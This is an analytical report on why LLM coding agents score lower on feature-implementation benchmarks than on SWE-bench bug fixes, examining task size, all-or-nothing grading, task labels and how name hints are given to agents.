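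GPT-4o is one of the few models to appear in all three of these papers. It scored at most 6.1% on FEA-Bench and 9.3% on the full Doc2Feat-Bench in Agentless. On SWE-Dev, where it wrote its code in one response, it scored 54.4% on the easy tasks and 19.1% on the hard ones. Even allowing for different set-ups and metrics, a GPT-4o score on feature tasks isn't meaningful without the name of the benchmark.

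### Newer models

The newest models tested in the FeatureBench paper are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex. Zhou and colleagues have since tested later models, and a mirror of the project's repository page shows their leaderboard as of 18 May 2026. The new scores are for the Lite set, a random sample of 30 of the 200 tasks. The table covers the Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models that Zhou and colleagues ran in OpenHands, except DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

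| Model | Tasks resolved (of 30) | Resolved rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 20.0 | 10 to 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 20.0 | 10 to 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 46.7 | 30 to 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 23.3 | 12 to 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 26.7 | 14 to 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2 | 6.7 | 2 to 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 26.7 | 14 to 44 |

The last column uses the Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a percentage from a small sample. If a model resolves a share p of n tasks, the interval runs between

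[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Opus 4.7, p is 14/30 and n is 30. The centre is then 0.470 and the half-width 0.168, which gives a range from 30% to 64%. The formula treats the tasks as independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks. Since an agent's successes tend to cluster in certain repositories, the real uncertainty is probably greater.

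The intervals are too wide to rank GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is better supported than it looks from their overlapping intervals, because both models attempted the same 30 tasks and can be compared task by task. If Opus 4.7 resolved the six tasks that Opus 4.6 resolved and eight more, a difference that lopsided would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If each model resolved several tasks that the other missed, the evidence is weaker. The leaderboard gives only totals, so it doesn't show which is the case.

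Opus 4.7's 46.7% is a score on Lite, so it isn't comparable with the 11.0% that Opus 4.5 scored on the full set. All seven configurations in the original paper did better on Lite than on the full set. Opus 4.5 in OpenHands, for example, scored 20.0% on Lite and 10.5% on the full set. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.7, it would resolve about 25% of the full set. This is a rough guess, because a stronger model may not gain equally on the easier and harder tasks.

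For Opus, the gap between SWE-bench Verified and the 30 Lite tasks has narrowed in points, and the ratio between the scores has fallen considerably. Opus 4.5 has a gap of 54.4 points (74.4 minus 20.0) and a ratio of 3.7. The leaderboard has no SWE-bench scores, but even if Opus 4.7 resolved every task in SWE-bench Verified, its gap would be 53.3 points and its ratio 2.1. The gap has narrowed partly because Opus 4.5 already resolved about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified, which left little room for improvement there.

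The other developers' models show smaller gains. OpenAI's solved six tasks with GPT-5.1-Codex (in the Codex scaffold) and eight with GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's went from two to eight. All these results date from May 2026 or earlier, so they do not cover later models.

### Do the rankings agree?

Four models have both SWE-bench Verified scores and OpenHands scores on FeatureBench. In the SWE-bench column that covers all four, the order from highest to lowest is Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder. On the full FeatureBench of 200 tasks, Opus solves 21, DeepSeek 11, Gemini nine and Qwen3-Coder seven. Only Gemini and DeepSeek change places, and a difference of two tasks is too small to show that DeepSeek is better. Ranked by passed rate, the models are in the same order on FeatureBench as on SWE-bench.

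The gaps between the models change more than their order. Opus and Gemini are 0.2 points apart on SWE-bench, or one task out of 500, but Opus resolves more than twice as many tasks as Gemini on FeatureBench. Gemini's low reasoning setting and faulty tool calls may account for some of this difference, so it isn't clear that Opus has a special advantage in writing features.

The reversal is clearer on Doc2Feat-Bench. With OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet is 0.8 points ahead of Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified but 12.3 points behind it on the feature tasks. With Agentless, the two are level. The scaffold can evidently determine which of two models with similar SWE-bench scores does better on features, and a SWE-bench lead of a point or two is not enough to predict which one will.

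## Does the gap remain inside a single benchmark?

The gaps of 32 to 70 points are between separate benchmarks, which differ in much more than the type of task. Comparing bug fixes with feature requests inside a single benchmark removes most of these other differences, because the same procedure produced all the tasks and a model attempts them with the same tools, limits and grading. If the model still does worse on the feature requests, the features themselves are more likely to be the cause.

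The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several benchmarks that include both bug fixes and features. One is SWE-PolyBench, whose 2,110 tasks in four programming languages cover bugs, features and refactoring. Three papers contain enough detail to compare a model's results on bug fixes and features.

### RealSWE

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) uses 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a newer issue-resolution benchmark with 731 tasks from larger and more complex repositories. GPT-5.4 labelled each problem statement a bug fix if existing behaviour was wrong, or a feature request if the writer wanted new or changed functionality. On a sample of 100 tasks, it agreed with human annotators 95% of the time. The final set has 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

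Kim and colleagues ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and averaged three runs per model. Each model attempted every task with the original problem statement and again with a shorter version that imitates what people type to coding agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved.

| Model | Bug fixes, original text | Features, original text | Gap | Bug fixes, short text | Features, short text | Gap |
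|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.4 | 48.3 | 11.1 | 49.0 | 42.9 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2 | 43.0 | 13.2 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 5.6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54.9 | 43.2 | 11.7 | 47.2 | 40.7 | 6.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 54.5 | 42.2 | 12.3 | 45.1 | 36.2 | 8.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3 | 33.7 | 16.6 | 40.1 | 33.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 54.7 | 45.5 | 9.2 | 45.5 | 41.4 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.5 | 27.7 | 12.8 | 35.2 | 24.9 | 10.3 |

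Every model resolves fewer feature requests than bug fixes. With the original text, the gap averages 12.4 points, and the bug-fix score is 1.2 to 1.5 times the feature score.

The size of the gap is uncertain. With about 190 tasks of each type, a different selection of tasks could easily move one model's gap by 10 points in either direction, so Qwen's 9.2-point gap would be weak evidence on its own. The agreement between the seven models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same tasks. If the sample contains unusually hard feature requests by chance, every model will score lower on them.

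With the short text, the average gap falls to 6.9 points, because bug-fix scores drop by 9.1 points on average and feature scores by only 3.7. Kim and colleagues traced much of the difference to the description of the desired behaviour. Removing it from bug reports lowered four models' scores by 8.0 points on average, while removing the reproduction steps, environment details and other extras lowered them by 1.8 points in total. A feature request can hardly omit this description, since its purpose is to request that behaviour. So about half of the gap in RealSWE depends on bug reports that state what should happen, which real users rarely do.

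Feature requests also require larger changes than bug fixes. The reference patch for a feature request changes 187 lines on average, compared with 82 for a bug fix. The medians, 118 and 36, differ by a larger ratio. A feature request typically touches four files, compared with two for a bug fix. Kim and colleagues take the larger patches as a sign that features are harder, which is reasonable, but these figures can't show whether a feature is harder than a bug fix of the same size.

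RealSWE draws its tasks from two sources, so it is not really a single benchmark. In the pool from which Kim and colleagues selected their tasks, 316 of the 384 feature requests (82%) came from SWE-bench Pro, but only 413 of the 845 bug fixes (49%) did. Pro is the harder source, so this imbalance may explain some of the gap. Comparing feature requests with bug fixes within Pro would test this.

### Bug fixes and features within SWE-bench Pro

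The data for this question come from *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, in which Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do worse when they build on code that another agent wrote. They ran each task twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code. The runs on human-written code are ordinary benchmark runs, because the agent starts from the project's original code and has to satisfy the original tests.

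Patel and colleagues ran four models in SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Pro and FeatBench. The models scored 8 to 19 points higher on bug fixes than on features. But the comparison pooled the four benchmarks and counted every Verified and Multilingual task as a bug fix. The bug-fix group therefore includes many easier Verified tasks, while the feature group comes mostly from Pro.

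They also report results by benchmark, so the results for Pro alone can be recovered by subtracting the other three. Patel and colleagues used Pro's own task labels, under which 79 of the Pro tasks are bug fixes and 88 are features.

| Model | Gap in the pooled results (points) | Pro bug fixes resolved (of 79) | Pro features resolved (of 88) | Gap within Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 14.8 | 36 (45.6%) | 38 (43.2%) | 2.4 |
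| GPT-5 | 8.2 | 27 (34.2%) | 34 (38.6%) | −4.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 10.0 | 33 (41.8%) | 38 (43.2%) | −1.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 19.1 | 34 (43.0%) | 35 (39.8%) | 3.3 |

Within Pro, the gap disappears. Two models do slightly better on bug fixes and two on features, and the average difference is almost zero. Another 22 tasks combine a feature with refactoring, and the models resolved only six or seven of them. If these tasks count as features, bug fixes lead by 2.5 points on average.

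This is too little data to establish that features are no harder. With 79 and 88 tasks and a single run of each, a model's gap could be about 15 points higher or lower by chance, so the true gap could be as large as RealSWE's. The selection of tasks may matter even more. Patel and colleagues kept only tasks that involve editing functions. They also emptied those functions, had each of the four models rewrite them, and kept a task in the comparison only if all four restored the old behaviour without already solving the task. Only 259 of Pro's 731 tasks passed. This filtering may have removed the harder features, along with features that consist mainly of new functions.

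Still, the results suggest that much of RealSWE's gap comes from its mix of sources. The same four models resolved 20 to 31 points fewer tasks on Pro than on Verified. If the 381 tasks kept the proportions of the original pool, the share drawn from Pro is 33 percentage points higher for feature requests than for bug fixes. If RealSWE's models also do 20 to 31 points worse on Pro, this difference in sources alone would put the score for feature requests about 7 to 10 points below that for bug fixes. That is more than half of the average gap of 12.4 points, though the estimate assumes that figures from one set of models and tasks apply to another.

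A task's source is also closely related to its size. In the tasks that Patel and colleagues considered, the reference patch changes an average of 5.2 files in Pro and 1.2 in Verified. Pro may be harder mainly because its changes are larger. If so, correcting for source also partly corrects for size.

The labels are another weak point. Kim and colleagues found only two refactoring tasks in all of Pro, while Pro's own labels mark 70 of the 259 tasks above as refactoring, plus the 22 mixed ones. They showed GPT-5.4 only the problem statement, so it may have read many refactorings as requests to change functionality. *One to More, More to One* (2026) classes 47.3% of Pro tasks as bug fixes, compared with 56.5% in RealSWE, so the two papers must disagree on at least 67 tasks. Their bug-fix shares for SWE-bench Verified are close, at 87.0% and 86.4%.

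Patel and colleagues' four models resolved 49 to 57% of the refactoring tasks in Pro, a higher share than for either bug fixes or features. This is odd because the paper cites earlier work, including the benchmark SWE-Compass, as evidence that refactoring and edits across several files are harder for agents than localised fixes. Either these refactorings are comparatively easy or the filter favoured them.

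### An early result in seven other languages

The third comparison is older and covers languages other than Python. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, has 1,632 issue-resolution tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. After annotators had checked the tasks, the researchers sorted them into bug fixes, new features and optimisations of existing features. They broke down the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) by task type and language.

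The study ran the model in three scaffolds adapted to the new languages. The table shows the results for its version of OpenHands, converted from percentages to numbers of tasks.

| Language | Tasks in the benchmark | Bug fixes resolved | New features resolved | Optimisations resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 128 | 23 | 4 | 1 |
| TypeScript | 224 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| JavaScript | 356 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
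| Go | 428 | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| Rust | 239 | 31 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 128 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| C++ | 129 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 1,632 | 114 | 29 | 8 |

The ByteDance researchers report that success rates are consistently highest for bug fixes, lower for new features and lowest for optimisations. They conclude that agents are good at localised repairs but struggle with work that requires a deeper understanding of what the user wants.

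However, the published percentages seem to be shares of all the tasks in a language, not success rates within each type. For Java with OpenHands, they are 17.97% for bug fixes, 3.12% for new features and 0.78% for optimisations. Apart from rounding, these add up to the model's overall score for Java, 21.88%. The same is true in 20 of the 21 combinations of language and scaffold. Success rates within each type would not add up to the overall score.

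Bug fixes could therefore rank first only because there are more of them. They account for 114 of the 151 tasks that the model resolved in OpenHands, or 75%. If they also make up 75% of the benchmark, the model resolved them at the same rate as the other tasks. If they make up 60%, it resolved about 12% of the bug fixes and 6% of the other tasks, which would be a substantial gap. The share of bug fixes in a benchmark built from GitHub issues could plausibly be above or below 75%, so these results don't establish that features were harder even for this older model.

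The order of the other two types, new features and then optimisations, also has exceptions. Optimisations score higher in three of the 21 combinations, two of them in Go, and the two types tie in several others. Many of these figures represent one or two tasks.

### The features that SWE-bench left out

SWE-bench's task filter is also a problem for every comparison that uses the benchmark's own tasks. Jimenez and colleagues dropped tasks whose tests first fail with an `ImportError` or `AttributeError`, a rule that Jiang and colleagues criticise for discarding legitimate features. Taken literally, the rule would also drop a bug report if the bug itself produced one of these errors, but it affects features far more.

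SWE-bench excludes feature tasks whose tests fail with an `ImportError` or `AttributeError` before the feature is written. A test that imports a new function `export_table` raises the first error, and one that calls a new method on an existing object raises the second. Tasks stay in the benchmark if their tests call an existing function with a new option, which usually causes a different error, or expect different output from an existing command, which fails only because the output is wrong.

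So the feature requests left in SWE-bench are mostly ones that tests can reach through existing names. Two examples that Kim and colleagues give from the web framework Django fit this description. One is a request for a `skip-checks` option on the existing `runserver` command, and the other is a request for the existing `makemigrations --check` command to exit without writing any files. These requests resemble FeatBench's edits to existing functions more than FEA-Bench's new components.

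The rule probably removed a large share of the features. Tasks that it would exclude make up 44% of Doc2Feat-Bench, which keeps them. If the rule removed the same share of feature requests from SWE-bench, there would have been about 120 without it for every 68 that remain (the number that Kim and colleagues count in SWE-bench Verified). Jimenez and colleagues report only the combined effect of all their checks, so the true figure may be quite different.

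The exclusion's effect on scores is harder to determine. Without hints, many of the excluded tasks would have been nearly impossible, so removing them raises the feature score and narrows the gap. If the agent knew the names, the same tasks might be no harder than the ones that stayed in. SWE-bench Pro takes this second approach. Its tasks include a list of requirements, and some also include an interface with function signatures, which Kim and colleagues passed on to the agent. Pro's features can therefore include new functions and classes, which makes it better than Verified for comparing the two types.

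### How much smaller are these gaps than those between benchmarks?

RealSWE's gaps of 9 to 17 points are well below the 32 to 70 points between SWE-bench Verified and the feature benchmarks, and Pro by itself shows no consistent gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro makes the contrast easier to see, because it has scores on several sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Resolved by DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes in RealSWE | 59.4% |
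| Feature requests in RealSWE | 48.3% |
| FeatureBench Lite | 26.7% (8 of 30) |
| Feature requests from DeepSWE | 0% (0 of 19) |

The last row comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks that Kim and colleagues considered as a third source. Only 19 of its 113 tasks contained the information they needed, and all 19 were feature requests. A preview version of the model resolved none of them. Kim and colleagues left the benchmark out because a score of zero gives no baseline to measure against.

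The model scores 11 points lower on feature requests than on bug fixes in RealSWE, and another 22 points lower on FeatureBench Lite. The samples in the last two rows are small, and Zhou and colleagues used OpenHands for FeatureBench, so the exact differences don't mean much. But the lower three rows are all feature work, and their scores range from almost 50% to zero, so knowing that a task is a feature request evidently doesn't help much in predicting whether this model can do it.

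Bug fixes also vary widely in difficulty. In the runs by Patel and colleagues, the four models resolved 63 to 75% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified but only 34 to 46% of the bug fixes from SWE-bench Pro. Each model's score dropped by 24 to 32 points, even though nearly all the tasks in both sets are bug fixes. GLM 4.7 dropped 24 points. With the same scaffold, it resolved 18 of 42 features on FeatBench, 23 points below its score on all the Verified tasks it attempted. For GLM, at least, switching to harder bug fixes lowered the score about as much as switching to features did.

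## How much of the gap comes from larger tasks and all-or-nothing grading?

If SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified mainly because its changes are larger, size may also explain much of the drop in scores on feature benchmarks. The table gives the average size of each benchmark's reference patches.

| Benchmark | Lines changed | Files changed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 14 | 1.2 |
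| SWE-bench, full set | 38 | 1.7 |
| FEA-Bench | 129 | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (three projects) | 146 | 3.4 |
| Doc2Feat-Bench Verified | 179 | 2.4 |
| SWE-Dev | 190 | 3 |
| FeatureBench L1 | 790 | 15.7 |

The figures for Pro come from *SWE-Proof* (2026), which covers three of Pro's projects. For the FeatureBench comparison, Zhou and colleagues report averages of 32.8 lines, 1.7 files and 9.1 fail-to-pass tests for SWE-bench, and 790.2 lines, 15.7 files and 62.7 tests for L1. Their SWE-bench averages match the full set, but the 74.4% score is for SWE-bench Verified. The average L1 patch is about 55 times as long as the average Verified patch, compared with 24 times using their SWE-bench average. Without comments and docstrings, the average L1 patch would still have roughly 500 lines.

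Some of this difference comes from how the tasks were selected. Zhou and colleagues set FeatureBench's minimums for lines and tests to challenge the best agents, while OpenAI's screening reduced the average SWE-bench patch from 38 lines to 14. Doc2Feat-Bench has no minimum size, and its average is 179 lines both before and after screening. Its features are therefore about five times as long as SWE-bench's issue fixes before screening and 12 times as long afterwards.

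### Longer issue fixes are harder too

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests AI models, breaks scores down by how long annotators thought a developer would need for each task. These estimates roughly track the size of the fix. According to Brand and Denain, the reference patches average 5 changed lines for tasks under 15 minutes, 14 lines for those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 50 lines for those between one and four hours. Only three tasks have estimates above four hours. The table compares the leaderboard results with FeatureBench Lite scores for seven models, as percentages of tasks resolved.

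| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) | FeatureBench Lite (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 62 | 29 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 74 | 43 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88 | 75 | 40 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 75 | 43 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 76 | 50 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 81 | 50 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 79 | 64 | 46.7 |

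Every model does much worse on the longer fixes. If all of SWE-bench Verified were like the 42 tasks in the third group, Opus 4.5 would score about 40%, and its gap to the full FeatureBench would be about 30 points instead of 64. The patches in that group are still only about a sixteenth as long as the average L1 patch.

The models also score about the same on the shortest fixes, while their scores on longer fixes rise roughly in step with their FeatureBench scores. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the FeatureBench Lite score more than doubled and the score on one-to-four-hour fixes rose from 43% to 64%, but the score on the shortest fixes did not change. This suggests that long issue fixes and feature implementation require some of the same abilities, though the samples are small and the settings may differ between the two benchmarks.

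Time to fix now makes little difference to the newest models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 resolves 98%, 97% and 90% of the tasks in the three time-to-fix groups. It may be better at long tasks, but contamination could produce the same pattern.

Unfair tests exaggerate the effect of size. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags tasks whose tests require something the issue does not specify, including 13% of the fixes under 15 minutes and 58% of those over an hour. Across all tasks, the average resolved rate of 30 leading submissions falls from about 86% to 38% between the shortest and longest fixes. Without the flagged tasks, it falls from 93% to 68%, so the drop shrinks by about half, to 25 points.

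Models also score lower on larger tasks in other issue-resolution work. On *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile apps in which 65% of the reference patches exceed 50 lines, models that had to find the relevant files resolved 14 to 16% of tasks with patches of up to 10 lines. No model resolved more than 1.5% of those with 51 to 100 lines. Scores were low even for the small patches, but these results show that models can do as poorly on issue fixes as on FeatureBench if the fixes are large.

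*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports a gentler decline on SWE-bench Verified. The agent resolved 81.7% of tasks where it changed one to four lines and 41.7% where it changed more than 100. The correlation between patch length and success is only −0.197, so length accounts for about 4% of the variation in outcomes. Longer patches may also be a result of failure rather than a cause, since an agent that has misunderstood a problem may write more code.

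Line counts also miss much of what makes a task hard. *DDBench* (2026) tests agents on bugs in distributed systems, where several computers work together. Among bugs with fixes of exactly six lines, the share of the ten models that succeeded ranged from 10% to 90%, and all ten failed on one bug with an 11-line fix. A short patch can therefore take a lot of reasoning to find. Longer patches may also be mostly routine. *SWE-Proof*, which writes formal specifications of what each fix should do, found that Pro's specifications cover no more functions than those for SWE-bench Verified, even though Pro's patches are ten times as long.

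### Size among feature tasks

Zhou and colleagues report that Opus 4.5's passed rate was clearly lower on FeatureBench tasks with more lines. The age of the task made little difference.

Task length alone does not explain the differences between repositories. The mlflow tasks average 733 lines and the Transformers tasks 495, yet Opus in OpenHands resolved 20% of the mlflow tasks and 3% of the Transformers tasks. The Transformers tasks have more tests, 91 on average compared with 26, so all-or-nothing grading could explain some of this. But Opus also had a lower passed rate on them, 33% compared with 54%, which all-or-nothing grading does not affect.

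Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 resolved 19.0% of FEA-Bench tasks that add one function, 8.2% of those that add two, and 5.5% of those that add three or more. These results show that larger features are harder than smaller ones. Li and colleagues take them as a sign that adding features is harder than fixing bugs, but all these tasks add features.

Jiang and colleagues come closer to comparing tasks of equal size. They split the 114 verified Doc2Feat-Bench tasks by whether the reference patch changes one file or several. With OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder resolved 32 of the 61 single-file tasks (52.5%) and 11 of the 53 multi-file tasks (20.8%). Most SWE-bench Verified tasks change a single file, so the single-file score is a fairer comparison with Qwen3-Coder's 69.6% on that benchmark. Using it reduces the gap from 32 points to 17. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the gap falls from 45 points to 31.

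This adjustment is crude. The SWE-bench scores still include some multi-file tasks, and removing them would probably widen the remaining gap. But a single-file feature may need many more lines than a typical bug fix, so also matching tasks on length could narrow the gap.

Shayanfar and colleagues tested whether seven task indicators were associated with success in each of their six agent configurations. They divided each indicator into ranges and compared how resolved and unresolved runs were distributed among them. The association was statistically significant for all 42 combinations of indicator and configuration.

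Cramér's V measures how strongly the range a task falls into on each indicator is associated with whether the agent resolved it. It runs from 0, where the range doesn't help predict the outcome, to 1, where the range determines it. The reported values are between 0.14 and 0.35. Because there are only two outcomes, the square of V is the share of the variation in outcomes that the ranges account for, so each indicator accounts for about 2 to 12%.

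Resolved runs tended to involve changes that were less spread out and affected less central code. The strongest indicator in every configuration was how evenly the changed lines were divided among files. This measure is zero for any single-file patch, so it partly reflects whether a task involves more than one file. Unresolved runs were more common in the middle of the novelty range, where a patch both adds and removes code, than at either end. Tasks that mostly add code were not especially hard, which is some evidence against the idea that agents struggle with new code as such.

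However, none of the seven indicators measures the total size of a patch. Shayanfar and colleagues also pooled all five benchmarks without adjusting for which benchmark a task came from. SWE-bench Verified is easier than the others, and most of its patches change a single file, so the associations may partly reflect differences between benchmarks. The associations can't show how much of the gap is due to size.

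### What all-or-nothing grading does to the score

A larger task usually has more tests, and an agent has to pass all of them. Suppose that it passes each fail-to-pass test with probability 0.97, regardless of how it does on the others. Its chance of passing all n tests is 0.97ⁿ:

- With SWE-bench's average of 9.1 tests, 0.97^9.1 = 0.76, so the agent resolves 76% of tasks.
- With FeatureBench L1's average of 62.7 tests, 0.97^62.7 = 0.15, so it resolves 15%.

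These figures are very close to Opus 4.5's actual scores of 74.4% and 10.5%. It seems that an agent equally skilled at both kinds of task could show nearly the whole gap just because FeatureBench has more tests.

But the calculation also predicts that the agent will pass 97% of FeatureBench's tests, and Opus's passed rate in OpenHands was only 45.5%. Opus resolved 10.5% of the tasks and passed every fail-to-pass test in those, so its average passed rate on the others must have been (45.5 − 10.5) / 89.5, or 39%. It therefore wasn't missing most tasks by one or two tests. The match on the SWE-bench side is also partly luck, because the median task there has only one fail-to-pass test and a minority with many more raise the average to 9.1.

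The tests aren't independent either. If Opus passed each test independently with probability 0.455, its chance of passing 62.7 of them would be effectively zero. It resolved 10.5% of the tasks because results cluster. Tests for the same feature run much of the same code, and a single bad import can make a whole test file fail. Optuna, a library for tuning machine-learning models, seems to have a single task in FeatureBench, with 28 tests. Opus passed 14.3% of them (4 tests) in OpenHands and 92.9% (26 tests) in Claude Code.

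One way to allow for this is to give each task its own probability p of passing each test, which is high if the agent has basically understood the task and low if it has not. The passed rate is then the average of p over all tasks, and the resolved rate is the average of pⁿ. If p is the same for every task, this is the original calculation. If p is 0 or 1 for every task, the tests in a task all pass or all fail, and the resolved rate equals the passed rate however many tests there are. Opus's results lie between these extremes.

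For a rough estimate, suppose that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With its two parameters at about 0.30 and 0.35, the distribution has an average of 0.455 and gives a resolved rate of 10.5% at 62.7 tests per task. The curve is U-shaped, so p is near 0 or near 1 for most tasks. With only 9.1 tests per task, the same distribution gives a resolved rate of about 21%. By this estimate, the extra tests account for about 10 of the 64 points between Opus's SWE-bench and FeatureBench scores. A different distribution would give a somewhat different figure, and the calculation ignores pass-to-pass tests.

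Strict grading can account for at most 35 points of the 64-point gap, and this limit doesn't depend on any distribution. If both benchmarks gave partial credit, Opus would score 45.5% on FeatureBench and at least 74.4% on SWE-bench, since every task it resolved would still count in full. That would leave a gap of at least 29 points.

Even 45.5% may be too high if FeatureBench's code removal left some tests passing. Six of the seven configurations had the same passed rate in the project manager hatch (3.8%), and six of the seven did in the type checker mypy (25.0%). Tests that still passed after the removal would produce this pattern, though it could also arise if the configurations made the same mistakes.

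All-or-nothing grading does decide the outcome of a few tasks. On the packaging library, whose tasks average 294 tests, Opus passed 91% of the tests but resolved no tasks. On trl, a library for training language models, it passed 98% of about 350 tests and again resolved none. A developer might be able to fix the remaining failures in a few minutes, or the failed tests might be the ones that matter most. The passed rate doesn't show which is true, because it weights every test in a task equally.

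All-or-nothing grading can explain less of the gap on Doc2Feat-Bench. Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands resolved 37.7% of the verified tasks and passed an average of 50.5% of each task's fail-to-pass tests. Partial credit would therefore remove at most 13 points of its 32-point gap. For Claude 4 Sonnet, it would remove at most 11 of 45 points. On the tasks they failed, Qwen3-Coder passed about 20% of the tests and Claude about 15%. These averages are low partly because some patches were unusable and passed no tests.

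### Is size a confound or part of the work?

A confound is a difference between two groups that affects their results in a way people mistakenly attribute to something else. Whether task size is a confound here depends on what the score gap is supposed to measure.

Task size is arguably a confound because "worse at features" implies that models struggle to add behaviour, beyond struggling to make large changes. Many of these models would probably fail at an 800-line bug fix too. FeatureBench also leaves out small features, so a team that mostly needs small additions would learn little from Opus's 11.0%.

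Others would say that features are inherently larger, since a new capability needs code for its normal behaviour, its options and its errors, and often connections to several existing modules. A bug fix can leave most of this alone. The difference in size appears in Doc2Feat-Bench, which has no minimum size, and in RealSWE, where the median patch for a feature request is about three times as long as for a bug fix. If being a feature makes a task larger, and being larger makes it harder, then adjusting for size removes part of the effect being measured. The small features and huge bug fixes left in a size-matched comparison may also be unusual examples of their kinds.

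Each argument is right for a different question. An estimate of how often an agent will complete the features that people actually request should include the effect of their typical size, but a test of whether models lack a particular ability to build features has to hold size constant. FeatureBench's 100-line minimum is a problem for both purposes because it makes the tasks larger than a natural selection of features would be.

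The comparison that would separate size from task type is easy to describe. Researchers would take issue fixes and features from the same projects and give the same model the same scaffold, limits and kind of problem statement. They would group the tasks by the number of changed lines without comments, the number of changed files and the number of fail-to-pass tests. Within each size group k, they would subtract the resolved rate for features, Fₖ, from the rate for issue fixes, Iₖ. The matched gap is then

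matched gap = Σ wₖ(Iₖ − Fₖ)

where wₖ is the share of all the features that fall into group k. If the matched gap is close to zero, size and the number of tests account for the ordinary gap. If it stays close to the ordinary gap, something else about features makes them harder. Reporting passed rates for the same groups would show how much of any remaining gap comes from strict grading.

SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench are unsuitable for comparing similarly sized tasks because their patch sizes barely overlap. Even the one-to-four-hour fixes in Verified average only 50 lines, half of FeatureBench's minimum. Doc2Feat-Bench and the full SWE-bench are a better pair. They share ten projects, and about four-fifths of Doc2Feat-Bench's patches and nearly all of SWE-bench's are under 200 lines. Researchers would still have to rewrite the problem statements in a common form, since Doc2Feat-Bench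 provides documentation and SWE-bench provides an issue.

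## How much depends on what the agent is told?

An agent can build a working feature and still fail the task because it gave a function a different name from the one the tests use. Suppose someone asks for a way to remove repeated rows from a table, and the agent writes a function called `drop_repeats`. The project's developers called theirs `remove_duplicates`, and the hidden tests call it by that name, so every test stops with an error and the task counts as unresolved. This rarely happens with bug fixes, because the faulty function already has a name.

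New files cause similar trouble, since a test imports a function from a particular place. *NoCode-bench* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Doc2Feat-Bench paper, reports that 13.6% of its 634 feature tasks require a new file, compared with 1.7% of tasks in the full SWE-bench.

SWE-bench excludes tasks whose tests rely on names the agent hasn't been given, and FeatBench mostly avoids them. FEA-Bench and FeatureBench give the agent the names and signatures. Li and colleagues treat matching names as a precondition for completing a FEA-Bench task, because the developers' tests use those names.

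### Working out which names to reveal

For Doc2Feat-Bench, Deng and colleagues wrote a script to find the names that the tests need and the documentation leaves out. It lists the names of files, classes, functions and attributes in the source files that the developers changed, before the change (F) and after it (F′). It does the same for the test files (T and T′). If D is the set of names in the documentation change, then

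hints = [(F′ − F) ∩ (T′ − T)] − D

The minus sign takes the members of one set out of another, and ∩ keeps what two sets have in common.

In an invented example, a library for handling tables can already export to CSV, and its developers add export to spreadsheets. Before the change, the source file contains `Table` and `to_csv`, and the test file contains those two names and `test_csv`. Afterwards, the source file also contains `to_sheet`, `SheetWriter` and `cell_ref`, and the test file also contains `to_sheet`, `SheetWriter` and `test_sheet`. The new documentation tells users to call `to_sheet` and mentions no other new name.

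| Step | Names left |
|---|---|
| New in the source file (F′ − F) | `to_sheet`, `SheetWriter`, `cell_ref` |
| New in the test file (T′ − T) | `to_sheet`, `SheetWriter`, `test_sheet` |
| New in both | `to_sheet`, `SheetWriter` |
| New in both and not documented | `SheetWriter` |

The agent therefore gets the hint `SheetWriter`. It doesn't learn about `cell_ref`, and it doesn't need to, because no test uses that helper.

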